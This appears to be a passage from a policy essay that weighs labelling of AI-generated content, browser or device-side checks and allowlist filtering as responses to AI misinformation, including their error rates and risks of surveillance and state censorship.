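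The audit probably overstates the platforms' performance, because the researchers counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it. They also note that earlier studies found labels can reduce belief in true claims made with AI and increase belief in unlabeled misleading AI material. A system that labels a third of deepfakes could therefore make the other two-thirds more convincing.

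A wrong label is much less harmful than a wrong block because the post stays up, but creators often can't contest it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let creators appeal when their human-made work is labelled as AI-made. YouTube lets creators remove a label that its own detector applied, unless the label rests on more reliable evidence, such as a hidden mark. This corrects mistakes quickly, but it also lets dishonest creators remove accurate labels.

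None of this is network-level filtering. A government can still abuse it, because platforms that add labels can also delete posts, and enforcement officials decide what to pursue. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (September 2026) described a Chinese campaign that removed or penalised 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. These totals combine misinformation with violence, impersonation and material harmful to children, so they don't show how many of the posts were false.

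### Checks in the browser or on the device

A browser has the decrypted page, so it can inspect a single post without breaking the encryption in transit. It could check an image's watermark or signed record, or run a detector, and put a notice beside the post. A VPN wouldn't get around this, but using another browser would. The detector would make the same mistakes as in the network, but the reader could see the notice and ignore it or turn it off.

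A program that checks everything on the screen can also be used to watch the person reading. It has access to private messages and photographs that encryption protects from everyone else. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and colleagues argued that scanning on the device creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone, and that governments could extend it to new kinds of material. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to compare photographs on iPhones with known child abuse images before people uploaded them to iCloud. It postponed the plan a month later after strong criticism and abandoned it in December 2022.

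China nearly made such a program compulsory in 2009, when it told computer makers to include software called Green Dam with every new PC. Officials presented it as a filter for pornography. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that it also blocked political phrases and had flaws that would let a malicious website take control of the computer. The government postponed the requirement the day before it was due to take effect.

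How much a check reveals about a person's reading depends on its design. In the traditional version of Safe Browsing, the browser keeps shortened fingerprints of dangerous addresses and contacts Google only when one matches, so Google doesn't learn of most visits. That method works for checking a list, but a program that judges whether a claim is true has to look for evidence, and if it does so online, its searches reveal what the person is reading. A filter that the owner installs, controls and can remove carries much less risk of abuse than one the state requires, but protects only the people who choose it.

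### Letting through only approved sites

An allowlist removes the need to recognise falsehoods. Officials approve certain sites, and providers block everything else, as Russia has done during its mobile internet shutdowns. This is hard to evade because it also blocks most VPN servers.

It also overblocks by design. A list of a million sites, far longer than Russia's, would include only 0.4% of the 262 million domains that Sommese and colleagues searched. Popular sites get most of the visits, so readers would run into fewer blocks than that figure suggests. But even if the approved sites accounted for 98% of what people opened, someone who opened 200 items a day would be wrongly blocked about four times, compared with twice under the filter with a 1% false positive rate.

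Choosing sites by popularity would exclude many small businesses. Liu and colleagues found that several public rankings of popular sites, combined, covered only about 38% of the domains behind customers' complaints about wrong blocks. About half of those domains ranked below the top five million. Anyone starting a new website would have to apply for permission before the public could see it.

An allowlist wouldn't keep out most AI-generated falsehoods unless it excluded the large platforms. If YouTube, Facebook and X were on it, fake videos would arrive through them as before. The same is true of popular hosting services. Weebly, a website builder, is among the world's most popular domains, and criminals have used it to host malicious pages.

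A parent might reasonably accept all this on a small child's tablet. Applied to a whole country, it would let officials decide who may publish at all, and they could block a critic just by not answering an application.
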